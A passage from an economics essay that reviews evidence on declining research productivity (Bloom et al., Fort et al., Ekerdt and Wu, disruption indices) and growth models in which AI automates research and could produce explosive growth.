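| Half of that research is now for other uses, such as solar cells and sensors | 4-fold |
| The best people have moved to software, so the average researcher has a quarter as many ideas | no change |
| Older, more bureaucratic firms make research half as effective | half the original level |

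Only the first adjustment uses data on the chip industry. The loss of talent is a guess based on studies of mathematically gifted children, and it overlaps with the wage adjustment if less able researchers earn less. If bureaucracy makes research yield less, as the last adjustment assumes, then research productivity has arguably still fallen, though not because of a shortage of ideas. Guzey and colleagues themselves think it extremely unlikely that the effort needed to double transistor counts stayed constant. But the exercise shows that an estimate of 18-fold could easily be wrong by a factor of two or four.

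An error of this size has little effect on β for chips. Using the 8-fold estimate lowers β from 0.19 to 0.14 and using Intel alone raises it to 0.39, but all three values are far below 1.

The criticism of TFP is more damaging. US TFP fell by about 2 percent between 1973 and 1982. Over the same years, the number of transistors on a leading chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000, average crop yields rose 16 percent and life expectancy rose by 2.6 years. Italy had higher TFP in 1970 than in 2019, although its real income per person doubled. Technology did not go backward in either country, so recessions, energy prices and badly allocated capital can outweigh innovation in TFP statistics, sometimes for decades.

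Free digital services add to the measurement problem. Wikipedia replaced printed encyclopedias that people paid for, so measured output may have fallen even as readers gained access to far more information. Guzey and colleagues conclude that economists should never use total factor productivity (TFP) to measure innovation, and that nobody knows whether ideas are getting harder to find.

The error would have to be very large to change the answer about acceleration. Research effort grew by 4.3 percent a year, so with λ = 1 and steady growth, the return to research would exceed 1 only if technology had grown faster than that. Technology would then have improved more than 20-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, whereas measured TFP rose only about 3-fold. An error this large is hard to believe, even allowing for the internet, most of whose benefits arrived late in the period. A smaller error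 is quite plausible. If the true growth rate was 3 percent, for example, β would be about 1.4 and the return to research about 0.7.

Erdil and colleagues tried several ways of estimating the idea production function on US TFP and on software, and concluded that statistical techniques cannot fully overcome problems of measurement and of choosing the right model. A review essay published by the OECD nevertheless found considerable agreement in the data that constant research effort has generally not produced constant percentage gains in the measures economists use. The disagreement is mostly about how to interpret this, and later work has proposed that patents or a changing mix of talent could explain part of the decline in research productivity.

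### Growth by constant amounts

The economist Brad DeLong objected as soon as the draft appeared that perhaps nobody should have expected constant percentage gains. In *Should-Read* (2017), he accepted that progress was getting harder by the measure Bloom and colleagues had chosen, but asked why that measure should be the benchmark.

Philippon's *Additive Growth* (2022) offers evidence for a different benchmark, in which TFP rises by a constant amount each year instead of a constant percentage. If US TFP is set to 1 in 1947, it has since risen by about 0.025 a year. That increase amounted to 2.5 percent growth at first, 1.25 percent by 1987, when TFP had reached 2, and 1 percent by 2007. On this view, constant annual increases explain the productivity slowdown that has puzzled economists since the 1970s.

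*Is Growth Additive?* (2026), a follow-up by Callum Jones (not Charles), López-Salido and Philippon, tests this more formally by comparing an additive model with an exponential one on US data from 1890 to 2022. Both models allow the trend to change gradually. At each date, each model forecasts TFP ten years ahead from earlier observations and is scored by the probability it gave to the actual outcome.

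The test initially gave the exponential model a 90 percent probability. That probability changed little until the 1970s, but by the end of the period the additive model had a probability close to 100 percent. The additive model's average squared forecast error was less than half that of the exponential model. It also forecast better in almost all of the 23 countries in the main international dataset, and TFP in South Korea and Taiwan rose in roughly straight lines even during their economic miracles. The evidence for China was ambiguous.

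A probability near 100 percent is less decisive than it sounds because the test compares only two models. Callum Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they could not reject a curve that bends upward more gently than an exponential. One contributor to an online forum, in *Discussion on Thomas Philippon's paper on TFP growth being linear*, cited a critique of the original paper. According to the critique, exponentials do better over longer periods in a fair comparison, and the straight line's recent success is due more to assumptions about random errors than to the growth model. The 2026 tests address part of this critique, since they gave the same result for the United States under several other assumptions about the trend and the errors.

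A single straight line describes the longer record less well. Philippon finds that the yearly increase in productivity changed in the late 1600s, the early 1800s and around 1930. In the US estimates, it more than tripled between the 1920s and 1950. A series of straight lines, each steeper than the last, can look much like exponential growth over a long period. The additive model describes growth within each period well but doesn't explain why a new period begins, which matters more for predicting acceleration.

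### What additive growth would mean for acceleration

Constant steps correspond to β = 1 if research effort is constant. Callum Jones and colleagues therefore suggest that φ is close to 0 for the economy as a whole, or equivalently that β is close to 1. If λ is also 1, the return to research would be about 1, much higher than the 0.32 that Bloom and colleagues' estimate implies.

But research effort has not been constant. If it grows by 4.3 percent a year, it rises 5.6-fold in 40 years. If TFP doubles over those 40 years in equal steps, each unit of research effort adds less than a fifth as much to technology at the end as it did at the start. As a share of the doubled total, its contribution is about 9 percent of what it was. That gives a β of about 3.5, slightly higher than the published estimate. Callum Jones and colleagues accept that additive growth does not solve the puzzle of falling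 research productivity. Bloom and colleagues argued similarly in their reply to Guzey that if linear growth takes exponentially more research, exponential growth must be even harder to achieve.

So the benchmark makes less difference than it seems to. The two values of β lead to different predictions if technology starts to enlarge the research effort:

| Research effort | β = 1 | β = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
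| Constant | equal yearly steps, falling percentage growth | shrinking yearly steps, rapidly falling percentage growth |
| Doubles when technology doubles | steady exponential growth | falling percentage growth |
| Rises 4-fold when technology doubles | accelerating growth | falling percentage growth |
| Rises 16-fold when technology doubles | accelerating growth | accelerating growth |

These results assume λ = 1, and any duplication of research would make acceleration harder in both columns. With β = 1, the economy would be at the threshold, so even a modest extra feedback, such as using higher output to buy more machines to do research, could make growth accelerate. But β can be this low only if most of the measured rise in research effort was irrelevant to TFP. Formal research spending misses much innovation, as Callum Jones and colleagues point out, but for β to be 1, total research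 effort would have had to stay roughly flat since the 1930s.

Philippon's long-run projection includes no such feedback. Income per person rises by a larger amount each year because better technology leads firms to accumulate more capital, but percentage growth gradually approaches zero. If TFP continued to rise by 0.025 a year, its growth rate would fall to about 0.8 percent in 2027 and 0.45 percent a century later. The projection extends a straight line fitted to decades when technology did not add to the number of researchers, so it cannot show what would happen if technology began to add to them.

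## Since 2021: The dispute over what the measured decline means

Growth per researcher can fall even if ideas are as easy to find as ever. New ideas might spread less widely through the economy, or the average researcher might be less able. Recent studies have tried to separate these possibilities with data on patents, firms and earnings. The cause matters because the usual estimate of β for the whole economy, about 3, is based on the assumption that the entire decline comes from ideas getting harder to find. If something else contributed, the estimate is too high.

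### Patents per research dollar

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2025) examines separately how research produces ideas and how ideas produce growth. Bloom and colleagues infer the output of ideas from growth, so their method can't show which step has weakened. Fort and colleagues instead count US patents, which they matched to Census Bureau records of private nonfarm employers, following the firms from 1977.

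In the revised version of their paper, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) report that patents per dollar of research spending had risen to about 1.5 times their initial level by 2012–16, and that citations per dollar also rose. The result is less clear for breakthrough patents, whose wording differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones. Breakthroughs per dollar surged around the computer and internet boom, then fell back, but ended above where they started. The threefold rise since 1977 that Asterisk reported when writing about the 2025 version is therefore a poor description of the trend.

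The adjustment for inflation does not explain why Fort and colleagues disagree with Bloom and colleagues. Bloom and colleagues divide research spending by the wage of skilled workers, while Fort and colleagues adjust it for consumer prices. If skilled pay rises faster than prices, the consumer-price adjustment makes research inputs grow faster and patents per unit of input grow more slowly. For example, if real skilled pay rose by 30 percent over the period, a 1.5-fold rise in patents per dollar would be almost a twofold rise in patents per researcher. Fort and colleagues are therefore right to call their choice conservative.

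They also compared each firm with itself over time. In 1977–81, a firm obtained about 2.5 percent more patents when its accumulated research spending was 10 percent higher, and by 2012–16 it obtained almost 5 percent more. This is a correlation, and it concerns the returns to extra research at a single firm, which is closer to λ than to β.

The rise in patents per dollar depends partly on which firms are in the sample. Among listed companies, patents per dollar ended the period lower than they began, although citations and breakthroughs per dollar rose. Manufacturers' share of patents fell from over 70 percent in the 1970s to 30 percent in the 2010s. In that later decade, firms in the information sector, which includes software, produced 37 percent of breakthroughs. An average patent may need less research in these newer fields. Patents also leave out the ideas that firms keep secret, and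 nobody knows whether those have become harder to find.

### What a patent count can reveal about β

Bloom and colleagues' claim is about percentage gains, whereas patents per dollar is an absolute measure. If A is the stock of patents and λ is 1, the idea production function becomes

new patents per unit of effort = α · A^(1 − β)

Patents per unit of effort should rise in proportion to the stock of patents if β is 0, stay constant if β is 1, and fall only if β is above 1. A rise in patents per dollar is therefore evidence that β is below 1, but it does not show that β is 0.

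By Herzer's figure, the US patent stock grew 2.8 percent a year from 1980 to 2014, or about 2.6-fold in total. Patents per dollar rose only 1.5-fold over a similar period, so the percentage each dollar added to the stock was about 40 percent lower at the end than at the start. This gives a rough estimate for β of 0.6. Even by this measure, ideas got harder to find in the sense that matters for exponential growth, though much more slowly than in the economy-wide estimates.

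The same reasoning applies to another of the paper's tests. Fort and colleagues estimated how many patents firms obtained in each five-year period after adjusting for their research inputs. Only two of 18 versions of the estimate showed a significant long-term decline, which they count as evidence against ideas getting harder to find. But if the estimate stays flat while the stock of patents more than doubles, β is about 1. The estimate would have to rise as fast as the stock to support Romer's assumption that β is 0. Changes in patent law and the business cycle also affect the estimate, so the test is weak either way.

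Fort and colleagues acknowledge that more patents per dollar do not necessarily mean faster growth in the stock of ideas. They add that the growth rate of the total patent stock rose over the period, which would be hard to explain if β were far above 1.

A β of 0.6 implies a return to research of about 1.7, measured in patents. This return applies to productivity, and so strongly supports the possibility of acceleration, only if doubling the number of patents doubles productivity. Among the firms in the study, an extra 10 percentage points of growth in a firm's patent stock went with an extra 3.7 points of growth in sales per worker in 2012–17, up from 1.2 points in 1977–82. If the 2012–17 relationship held for the whole economy, doubling the number of patents would raise productivity by about 29 percent. Measured in productivity, β would then be 0.6/0.37, or about 1.6, and the return to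 research would be about 0.6.

This conversion is crude because it leaves out the benefits that one firm's patents bring to other firms, which could be large, and because growth from other causes may lead firms to patent more. But it shows that someone could accept all the patent evidence and still expect growth to slow when research effort only keeps pace with technology.

### Where the missing growth went

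Fort and colleagues found no sign that the link between a firm's patents and its growth had weakened. To find out what had weakened, they split the sales growth of patenting firms into a part predicted by patents, a part predicted by employment, and a remainder that includes trends common to all firms. The table adds up their five-year figures over two 20-year periods.

| Contribution to sales growth of patenting firms | 1977–1997 | 1997–2017 |
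|---|---|---|
| Growth in patents | 8 points | 11 points |
| Growth in employment | 21 points | 6 points |
| Everything else | 18 points | 8 points |
| Total (differs slightly from the sum because of rounding) | 45 points | 25 points |

The data began to include a census of financial firms in 1992, which inflates the earlier total somewhat. Even so, growth seems to have slowed because of factors other than patents. Fort and colleagues suggest that firms may now benefit less from each other's ideas. Firms with more than 10,000 workers produced 59 percent of breakthroughs in the 1990s but about 70 percent in the 2010s, and these firms may be able to stop competitors from using their breakthroughs.

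The table also supports an objection to the paper's title, because growth from patents per research dollar probably fell, which is roughly what Bloom and colleagues claimed. Real research spending almost tripled between the late 1970s and the 2010s, yet the contribution of patents rose only from 8 points to 11. Fort and colleagues attribute part of this puzzle to their growth measure, which assigns a very high growth rate to a firm's first patents, so the firm's later rates have to be lower.

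### Productive firms that do not expand

National productivity is an average across firms, weighted by their size, so it can rise without new ideas if the more productive firms expand. Suppose an economy has two firms with productivities of 100 and 50, and each improves by 1 percent a year. If the more productive firm's share of the economy also rises from 50 to 60 percent over a decade, national productivity grows by about 1.65 percent a year. If the shares then stop changing, growth falls to 1 percent a year, even though both firms innovate as before.

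Something like this may have happened in the United States. According to Asterisk, Ryan Decker and colleagues found in 2017 that productivity within the average firm was growing as fast as before, but that less productive firms had gained market share. Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates used a model to compare several possible causes, including corporate taxes, research subsidies and the cost of starting a firm. In the model, almost all of the change came from lagging firms catching up with market leaders less often, which Akcigit and Ates interpret as knowledge spreading more slowly. But according to the Asterisk essay, the model contains only a probability of catching up, which could have fallen for other reasons.

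*AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, published by the Economic Innovation Group, where Goldschlag works, lists more possible causes. Slower labour force growth since the 1970s has reduced the number of new firms. Large firms may also use political influence to hold back competitors, although research by Goldschlag and Alex Tabarrok found that federal regulation alone can't explain the loss of dynamism. The article concludes that even millions of AI researchers might not bring a productivity boom if their ideas don't spread beyond the firms that first use them.

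These explanations fit the productivity slowdown much better than the long decline in research productivity. Slower growth accounts for only a small part of the 41-fold decline that Bloom and colleagues measured. If weaker competition caused the entire slowdown, research productivity would still have fallen 23-fold, or 4.3 percent a year, in line with the rise in research effort. With TFP growth of 1.5 percent, β would fall only from 3.4 to 2.9. These explanations could account for the whole decline only if markets had steadily worsened for 70 years.

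Reallocation is also a limited source of growth, because the best firms can't gain more share once they have the whole market. And it does little to explain the case studies. Crop yields might stagnate because farmers don't buy better seeds, as Asterisk suggests, but the number of transistors on a leading chip does not depend on its maker's market share.

### Research that protects firms and careers

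Some research may do little for productivity because firms do it to defend a market they already have. A firm can surround its product with a patent thicket, a group of patents that makes it risky for competitors to sell anything similar. Fort and colleagues leave out a firm's citations of its own patents, partly because those citations may reflect such thickets.

Defensive research would raise measured effort without adding much to technology. As an illustration, if none of the research in the 1930s was defensive but half of it was by the 2000s, productive research effort would have risen about 11-fold instead of 23-fold, and β would be about 2.8 instead of 3.4.

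The 2025 version of Fort and colleagues' paper reports that when a firm did more research, its number of patents rose by more than it used to, but the stock-market value of those patents rose by less. Asterisk takes this as a sign that markets reward innovation less than before. It could equally mean that the additional patents cover smaller advances, in which case patent counts overstate the output of ideas.

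Academic science might have a similar problem if adding to a popular topic is a safer way for researchers to build a career than starting a new one. A β estimated from such a system would partly reflect its incentives, and better incentives could raise research productivity even if the supply of ideas stayed the same. But the gain would be one-off unless incentives could keep improving indefinitely.

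### Less able recruits

In *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, Ekerdt and Wu (2024) count six times as many US researchers in 2017 as in 1960, and put their share of the labour force at 1.4 percent, up from 0.6 percent. If the people best suited to research were already doing it in 1960, later recruits would on average have been less able, and growth per researcher would have fallen even if ideas had not become harder to find.

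Nobody has a direct measure of research ability over this period, so Ekerdt and Wu infer it from earnings. In their model, people differ in how much they gain from college and in how good they are at research and at other graduate jobs, and they choose their education and jobs accordingly. As college expands to take in less able students, graduates' earnings should spread out, and they did. Ekerdt and Wu also look at people who change jobs. Between 2010 and 2015, researchers who left research had earned about 8 percent less than those who stayed, which suggests that people close to the borderline between research and other work are weaker researchers than average.

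The model implies that average researcher ability fell by 49 percent between 1960 and 2017. Nearly all of the fall comes from the rise in college graduates' share of workers, from about 10 percent to 37 percent. Graduates' choice between research and other graduate jobs slightly raised average researcher ability, because researchers became a smaller share of graduates. In the version forthcoming in the *American Economic Review*, which uses data up to 2021, Ekerdt and Wu estimate a fall of between 37 and 53 percent, depending on the assumptions.

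The model's main weakness is its assumption that selection caused the entire increase in earnings inequality among graduates. The estimated fall in ability is especially sensitive to this assumption, and technology or globalisation could also have widened the inequality by rewarding some skills more than others. One point in the model's favour is that it implies a change in graduates' earnings advantage close to an independent estimate. The model measures only the effect of who becomes a researcher, so if better schooling made everyone more capable, the average researcher's ability fell by less than 49 percent.

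Other evidence points in the same direction. Ekerdt and Wu (2026) compared two generations of Americans who took the same aptitude test. They found that scores among those who became scientists and engineers had shifted downward and spread out, with no such shift among other workers. They also found that inventors who obtained their first patent in the 1990s received about 13 percent fewer citations in the first ten years of their careers than those who started in the 1980s. The gap was about 30 percent for those who started in the 2000s and about 43 percent for those who started in the 2010s.

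The comparison controls for the year of the patent, so a general increase in the difficulty of inventing can't easily explain the pattern. Inexperience might explain it, since the later starters in any given year have had shorter careers. Ekerdt and Wu also mention the burden of knowledge, which could make each new generation take longer to become productive.

### Why dividing by wages may miss the change

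Bloom and colleagues divide research spending by the average graduate wage. This may not correct for a decline in average ability, because lower average ability also lowers the average wage.

Suppose an industry employs 100 equally able researchers at $100,000 each, for total spending of $10 million. It then expands to 200 researchers whose average ability is three quarters of the original level. If pay per unit of ability stays the same, average pay falls to $75,000 and total spending rises to $15 million. Dividing spending by average pay gives 200 researchers, so effort appears to have doubled, even though total ability rose by only 50%.

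The best reply is Bloom and colleagues' check using GDP per person. That measure depends much less on who goes to college, so the check limits how large the error is likely to be. But GDP per person is only a rough guide to what a researcher of constant ability would earn.

### How far the correction lowers β

A fall in ability of 37 to 53 percent over 61 years is 0.8 to 1.2 percent a year. The corrected β is the growth rate of research effort, or equivalently the rate of decline in research productivity, minus this annual fall in ability, all divided by TFP growth of 1.5 percent. The table applies the correction to Ekerdt and Wu's count of researchers, which grows by 2.6 percent a year, and to Bloom and colleagues' estimate that research productivity fell by 5.1 percent a year. All the figures assume λ = 1.

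| Fall in average ability | β, from Ekerdt and Wu's count | Return to research | β, from Bloom and colleagues' estimate | Return to research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 | 0.58 | 3.4 | 0.29 |
| 37% | 1.2 | 0.82 | 2.9 | 0.35 |
| 53% | 0.9 | 1.10 | 2.6 | 0.39 |

The choice of starting estimate matters more than the correction. Bloom and colleagues' series begins in the 1930s and includes the slowdown in growth, whereas Ekerdt and Wu's calculation begins in 1960 and assumes that TFP grew at a constant rate. The figure of 2.6 percent also seems low. A sixfold rise over 57 years is about 3.1 percent a year, which would make β about 2.1 before correcting for a 49 percent fall in ability and 1.3 after, so the return to research would be below 1.

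In an economy of human researchers, the decline in ability stops once the research share of the workforce stops rising, so it should not affect long-run growth. If population grows by 1 percent a year, Ekerdt and Wu's correction therefore raises predicted long-run growth in income per person from 0.58 to 1.08 percent. Duplication, however, depends on the number of researchers and continues for as long as that number grows.

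Copies of an AI system all have the same ability, so doubling the number of copies would not lower average ability. Forecasts of machine research should therefore use a β that excludes the decline in human ability. If research effort doubled each time technology doubled, growth would speed up slightly with a β of 0.9 but slow down with a β of 2.6. However, identical copies might be more likely than people to try the same things. If this reduced λ to 0.8 and β were 0.9, the return to research would be just under 0.9, and growth would slow.

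### Are discoveries becoming less disruptive?

Other researchers have studied whether new work still changes the direction of its field. In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk published a study in *Nature* of 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. They used a disruption index, which scores a paper by how later work cites it. If later papers cite it without citing its sources, it has apparently replaced them, and its score moves toward 1. If they cite it together with its sources, it has apparently extended existing work, and its score moves toward −1.

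Suppose that within five years of a paper's publication, 10 papers cite it but none of its sources, 5 cite both, and 35 cite only its sources. The index is (10 − 5)/50, or 0.1. Park and colleagues found that the average index fell by more than 90 percent for papers between 1945 and 2010, and by more than 78 percent for patents between 1980 and 2010.

In 2024 Vincent Holst and colleagues argued that errors in the data caused much of this decline. If a database lists no references for a paper, it can't show later work citing the paper's sources, so a single citation gives the paper the maximum score of 1. Missing references are more common for older papers, which makes early science look more disruptive than it was. When Holst and colleagues removed papers and patents without recorded references, most of the decline disappeared. Alexander Petersen and colleagues pointed out that reference lists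 have also grown longer. A paper that cites 50 others is more likely to cite both a recent discovery and its sources than a paper that cites 10, even if the discovery is just as important.

Park and colleagues replied in 2025 that the decline remains statistically significant in their critics' data even without the works that have no references. They also objected that those data contain almost three times as many such works as the original study's data. Both sides could be partly right, since a decline across millions of papers can be statistically significant and still be much smaller than 90 percent. The original figures are probably too large, and the size of the remaining decline depends on the database and on how researchers treat missing references.

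Even the original result would be weak evidence about β, because the index measures neither research effort nor the size of an advance. Park and colleagues found that the number of highly disruptive works stayed fairly constant while the total grew. If growth depends mainly on those few works, a constant number of them could produce steady growth while research productivity falls. That would be consistent with the pattern Bloom and colleagues measured, but would not explain it. Fort and colleagues identified breakthrough patents by wording instead of citations and found that they did not become rarer per research dollar over a similar period, so measures of novelty differ even in the direction of the trend.

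### What each account implies for acceleration

Several of these accounts could be true at once, and their effects on β would combine. A 53 percent fall in ability and a rise in defensive research to half the total would together lower Bloom and colleagues' estimate of β from 3.4 to about 1.9, still well above 1. With Ekerdt and Wu's count, the fall in ability alone brings β close to 1. The table assumes λ = 1 and, except for the patent estimates, TFP growth of 1.5 percent a year.

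| Account of the decline | Estimate of β | Implication for accelerating growth |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas are getting harder to find (Bloom and colleagues) | 3.4 | Growth slows unless research effort rises more than tenfold each time technology doubles |
| Patents per dollar have not fallen (Fort and colleagues) | 0.6 measured in patents, perhaps 1.6 measured in productivity | The stock of patents could accelerate, but productivity would follow only if other firms also benefit from new ideas |
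| Productive firms expand less | 2.9 if this caused the whole slowdown | Better markets would raise growth for a time, and ideas from machines could meet the same obstacles |
| More research is defensive | 2.8 if half of research is now defensive | Machines would help only to the extent that firms use them for productive research |
| Researchers have become less able (Ekerdt and Wu) | 0.9–1.2 from their count, 2.6–2.9 from Bloom and colleagues' estimate | Copies of AI systems avoid this decline, but the return to research exceeds 1 only under the most favourable assumptions |
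| Discoveries are less disruptive (Park and colleagues) | No estimate | None without a measure of how much each discovery adds to technology |

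## Since 2017: Growth models in which machines do the research

In the long run, a human research workforce can grow only as fast as the population. Machines that do research have no such limit, because a richer economy can build more of them. Aghion, Jones and Jones put this possibility into standard growth models in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). They treat AI as the latest form of automation that began more than 200 years ago, and ask what happens as capital takes over tasks from labour in both production and research. In some cases, growth explodes even though ideas get harder to find.

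### More output, more machines, more research

When research software runs on a fixed stock of computers, doubling its efficiency only doubles research effort. If the economy can also build more machines, and some of them do research, doubling the level of technology more than doubles research effort. This is because better technology raises output, part of the extra output becomes new machines, and the new machines raise output again.

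To see how much more, suppose that output Y is

Y = A · K^a

where K is the stock of machines and other capital, and a is the strength of output's response to capital. If a is 0.5, for example, doubling the capital stock raises output by 41 percent. If the economy invests a constant share of its output, K eventually grows in proportion to Y, so

K = constant · A · K^a, which gives K = constant · A^(1/(1 − a))

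If a constant share of output pays for research by machines, research effort S also rises as A^(1/(1 − a)). The idea production function then becomes

growth of A = constant · A^(λ/(1 − a) − β)

Growth accelerates if the exponent is positive, which means that

λ > β(1 − a)

Trammell and Korinek derive an equivalent condition in their review of this literature, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised 2025). If a is 0, this condition reduces to the earlier one, that λ must exceed β. The larger a is, the more difficulty growth can withstand.

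If β = 3, roughly the estimate for the US economy, and λ = 1, each doubling of technology cuts research productivity to an eighth, so research effort must rise eightfold to keep growth steady.

| a | Research effort after technology doubles | Growth rate after technology doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times as high | 0.25 times as high |
| 1/3 | 2.8 times | 0.35 times |
| 1/2 | 4 times | 0.5 times |
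| 2/3 | 8 times | unchanged |
| 3/4 | 16 times | 2 times |
| 0.9 | 1,024 times | 128 times |

The threshold is two thirds. At that value, doubling technology doubles output at first. Output then keeps rising as capital accumulates, until output and capital are both eight times as high as before. (Eight times as much capital raises output fourfold, and the doubled technology doubles it again.) This takes time, so the table shows what happens after capital has fully adjusted.

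Capital currently receives about a third of income, which puts the exponent a in Y = A · K^a near 1/3, well within the range where growth slows. People do most of the rest of the work, so for a to exceed two thirds, machines would have to take over at least half of labour's share of production, and the tasks still done by people must not slow down the others. The formula assumes this second condition, which is a strong one.

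### Why full automation defeats any finite β

If machines can do everything workers do, and land and raw materials are not scarce, doubling the machines doubles output. This is the factory argument again, except that the second factory no longer needs a second set of workers. In the equation, a is 1, so β(1 − a) is zero and any positive λ is enough.

When a = 1, the size of β no longer matters. Output is then A · K, where A is the number of new machines that one machine can build in a year. Even if technology never improves, the machines multiply exponentially, so research effort does too. Exponential growth in research effort is what technology needs to keep advancing when ideas get harder to find. But each advance also makes the machines multiply faster, so research effort grows at an ever-higher rate.

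A higher β slows this process but does not stop it. In this model, if the economy invests a constant share of output and machines do not wear out, technology eventually grows λ/(1 + β) times as fast as the stock of machines. If that stock starts out growing by 10 percent a year, then with λ = 1 and β = 3, technology grows by 2.5 percent a year at first. It takes 20 years to double, then 10 years to double again, then 5. With β = 30, the first doubling takes 155 years, but the second still takes half as long.

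Land and natural resources make *a* slightly less than 1. Trammell and Korinek put the share of income going to land and natural resources at under 5 percent, which suggests that *a* could reach about 0.95 under full automation. With λ = 1, growth would then accelerate for any β below 20. The estimates of β for the US economy are all far below 20.

The resource share might not stay so low. If machines became abundant and nothing could replace the land or energy they need, resource owners would receive a growing part of income, and a would fall. With β = 3, growth would stop accelerating once the resource share passed one third. Trammell and Korinek consider this unlikely to happen soon, since the world uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface. If energy use rose in step with output, output could double only about 12 times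 before energy use matched that sunlight. At 30 percent growth a year, those doublings would take a little over three decades. Resources would therefore probably allow a long period of acceleration before ending it.

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu show in *Explosive growth from AI automation* that growth could become very fast without any new technology. In their calculation, the economy spends its savings on ordinary capital and on AI systems that can each replace an average US worker. They estimate that the computing hardware to match a human brain costs about $15,000. At that price, output grows by more than 30 percent a year if the economy saves at least 20 percent of it, which is in line with past saving rates in Western countries.

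This calculation leaves out diminishing returns to research, but its result depends heavily on the cost of a machine worker. At $50,000 per worker, the economy would have to save 46 percent of its output. The estimate assumes software as efficient as the brain, and it covers computing and electricity but not the robot bodies that physical work would require.

### What the advocates and reviewers concluded

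Tom Davidson argued in a 2021 report that machines could restore the feedback that births provided before the demographic transition, when extra output led to more workers and more ideas. According to *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Davidson tentatively put the probability of explosive growth this century at 30 percent if sufficiently advanced AI arrives. "Explosive" here means that world output grows by more than 30 percent a year. At 30 percent, output doubles about every two years and eight months.

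Erdil and Besiroglu, who use nearly the same definition, put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even. Because this estimate covers both the automation and the growth, it implies at least a roughly even chance of explosive growth once automation happens. Davidson's 30 percent already assumes that advanced AI arrives, so the two estimates are further apart than they look.

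Their doubts are less about diminishing returns to research than about regulation, inputs that nobody can increase quickly, such as land and energy, and how fast automation would spread. Using Bloom and colleagues' return to research of 0.32, they calculate that growth would accelerate if a were above 0.68, and they argue that full automation would put a well above that. They argue that regulators could prevent explosive growth, but probably only through lasting global cooperation. They also caution against high confidence in their own estimate, because it applies growth models to conditions far outside the data economists have tested them on.

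Under the condition λ > β(1 − *a*), diminishing returns can do little to prevent acceleration once *a* is close to 1. But the result warrants some caution because it assumes an economy can reach such a value of *a*, and nobody has ever observed one that has.

Trammell and Korinek give no probabilities, but they conclude that growth would probably rise dramatically once machines can do enough of the work of production, whereas the effect of automating research alone is ambiguous. They also argue that full automation may come eventually even without rapid progress in AI, because rising wages will at some point make a machine worker worth buying, as long as someone can build one at some price.

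The economic data up to 2025 showed no sign of a growth explosion. Growth was not rising, information technology was not taking over the capital stock, and capital still complemented labour more than it replaced it. Trammell and Korinek point out that an explosion starting in research might give almost no warning in such figures, but this also means that the figures can provide little support for the hypothesis until shortly before the explosion.

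### Automating research but not production

Machines might learn to do research long before they can build houses or care for patients. Production would then still depend on people, and doubling technology would only roughly double output. Research effort rises in proportion to A, so growth accelerates only if λ exceeds β, as in the software example. Growth does not accelerate if the return to research is one third.

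Automation would still raise long-run growth if the population were growing. In Trammell and Korinek's model, the growth rate of technology rises from λ/β to λ/(β − λ) times the population growth rate. With a return (λ/β) of one third and population growth of 1 percent a year, it rises from 0.33 to 0.5 percent a year.

The short run could be very different, because the economy can move a lot of capital into research before the old limits apply again. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could support about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The total computing power of Nvidia chips in use had been doubling about every ten months. Spending on information processing equipment was still under 2 percent of US output, so it could rise much further.

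*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) works out the effect of a much larger surge, in which research effort grows fivefold every year for a decade. With β = 3.1, TFP rises about 50-fold, equivalent to more than 300 years of growth at the recent pace. The surge does not need to sustain itself, because the almost ten-million-fold rise in effort is enough to overcome even steep diminishing returns for ten years.

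The 50-fold figure assumes that λ is 1, however, and the result depends heavily on that value. If the return to research is the same but duplication is more serious, the same surge raises TFP about 16-fold with λ = 0.5 and only about twofold with λ = 0.2. Historical growth rates fit all three values equally well. Crowding could also worsen during the surge if machine researchers took the easily divided tasks first and left the ones that need many steps in sequence.

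Trammell and Korinek suggest that λ could be higher when machines do the research. Extra money for human research pays for more people, whose brains communicate slowly, whereas extra money for AI can pay for larger systems as well as more of them. But some research may depend on information that only everyday economic activity generates, such as what workers learn on the job. A large population of virtual researchers would then run short of new information, and progress would again depend on how fast the rest of the economy grew.

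### Research sectors that help one another

The models described so far have one kind of technology and one kind of research. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) divide research into several sectors, and progress or automation in one sector makes research in the others more productive. For example, better chips can run more AI researchers, who can improve AI software so that the same chips run even more researchers. Some of those researchers can then work on the next chips.

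This is a technological feedback loop. There is also an economic one, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even when no single sector could do so alone.

In a simplified version, doubling software efficiency, the computing power that a dollar of chips provides, or spending on chips doubles the amount of machine research labour. Suppose that when machines do 5 percent of the research tasks in a sector, doubling machine labour multiplies research effort there by 2^0.05, an increase of about 3.5 percent. Each sector's contribution to the loop is then its return to research multiplied by the share of its research tasks that machines do. The loop sustains acceleration if these contributions add up to more than 1.

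| Source of feedback | Return to research | Share of research automated | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI software | 0.8 | 100% | 0.80 |
| Chips | 5 | 5% | 0.25 |
| Rest of the economy, through spending on chips | 0.32 | 5% | 0.02 |
| Total | | | 1.07 |

The values are illustrative, not from Davidson and colleagues' simulation. The return of 0.8 for software is an assumption, chosen to be too low for software to accelerate by itself. The returns for chips and the whole economy are Bloom and colleagues' estimates. The last contribution is adjusted for capital, because a 1 percent gain in technology eventually raises output by about 1.5 percent when a is one third.

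Automating a twentieth of chip research is enough to push the total past 1. But this depends on a return of 5, which is very high and comes from counting transistors. If the return in terms of computing power per dollar were 2, chips would contribute 0.10, the total would be 0.92, and growth would slow. An economist who ignored chips or overestimated their return could therefore be wrong about whether growth would explode.

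The economic loop is weak in this example because people still do most of the work outside software. If machines did all the research and most of the production, the loop would be much stronger. Its contribution would be 0.32/(1 − a), which is above 1 whenever a is above 0.68, the same threshold Erdil and Besiroglu found.

### What produces a singularity within six years

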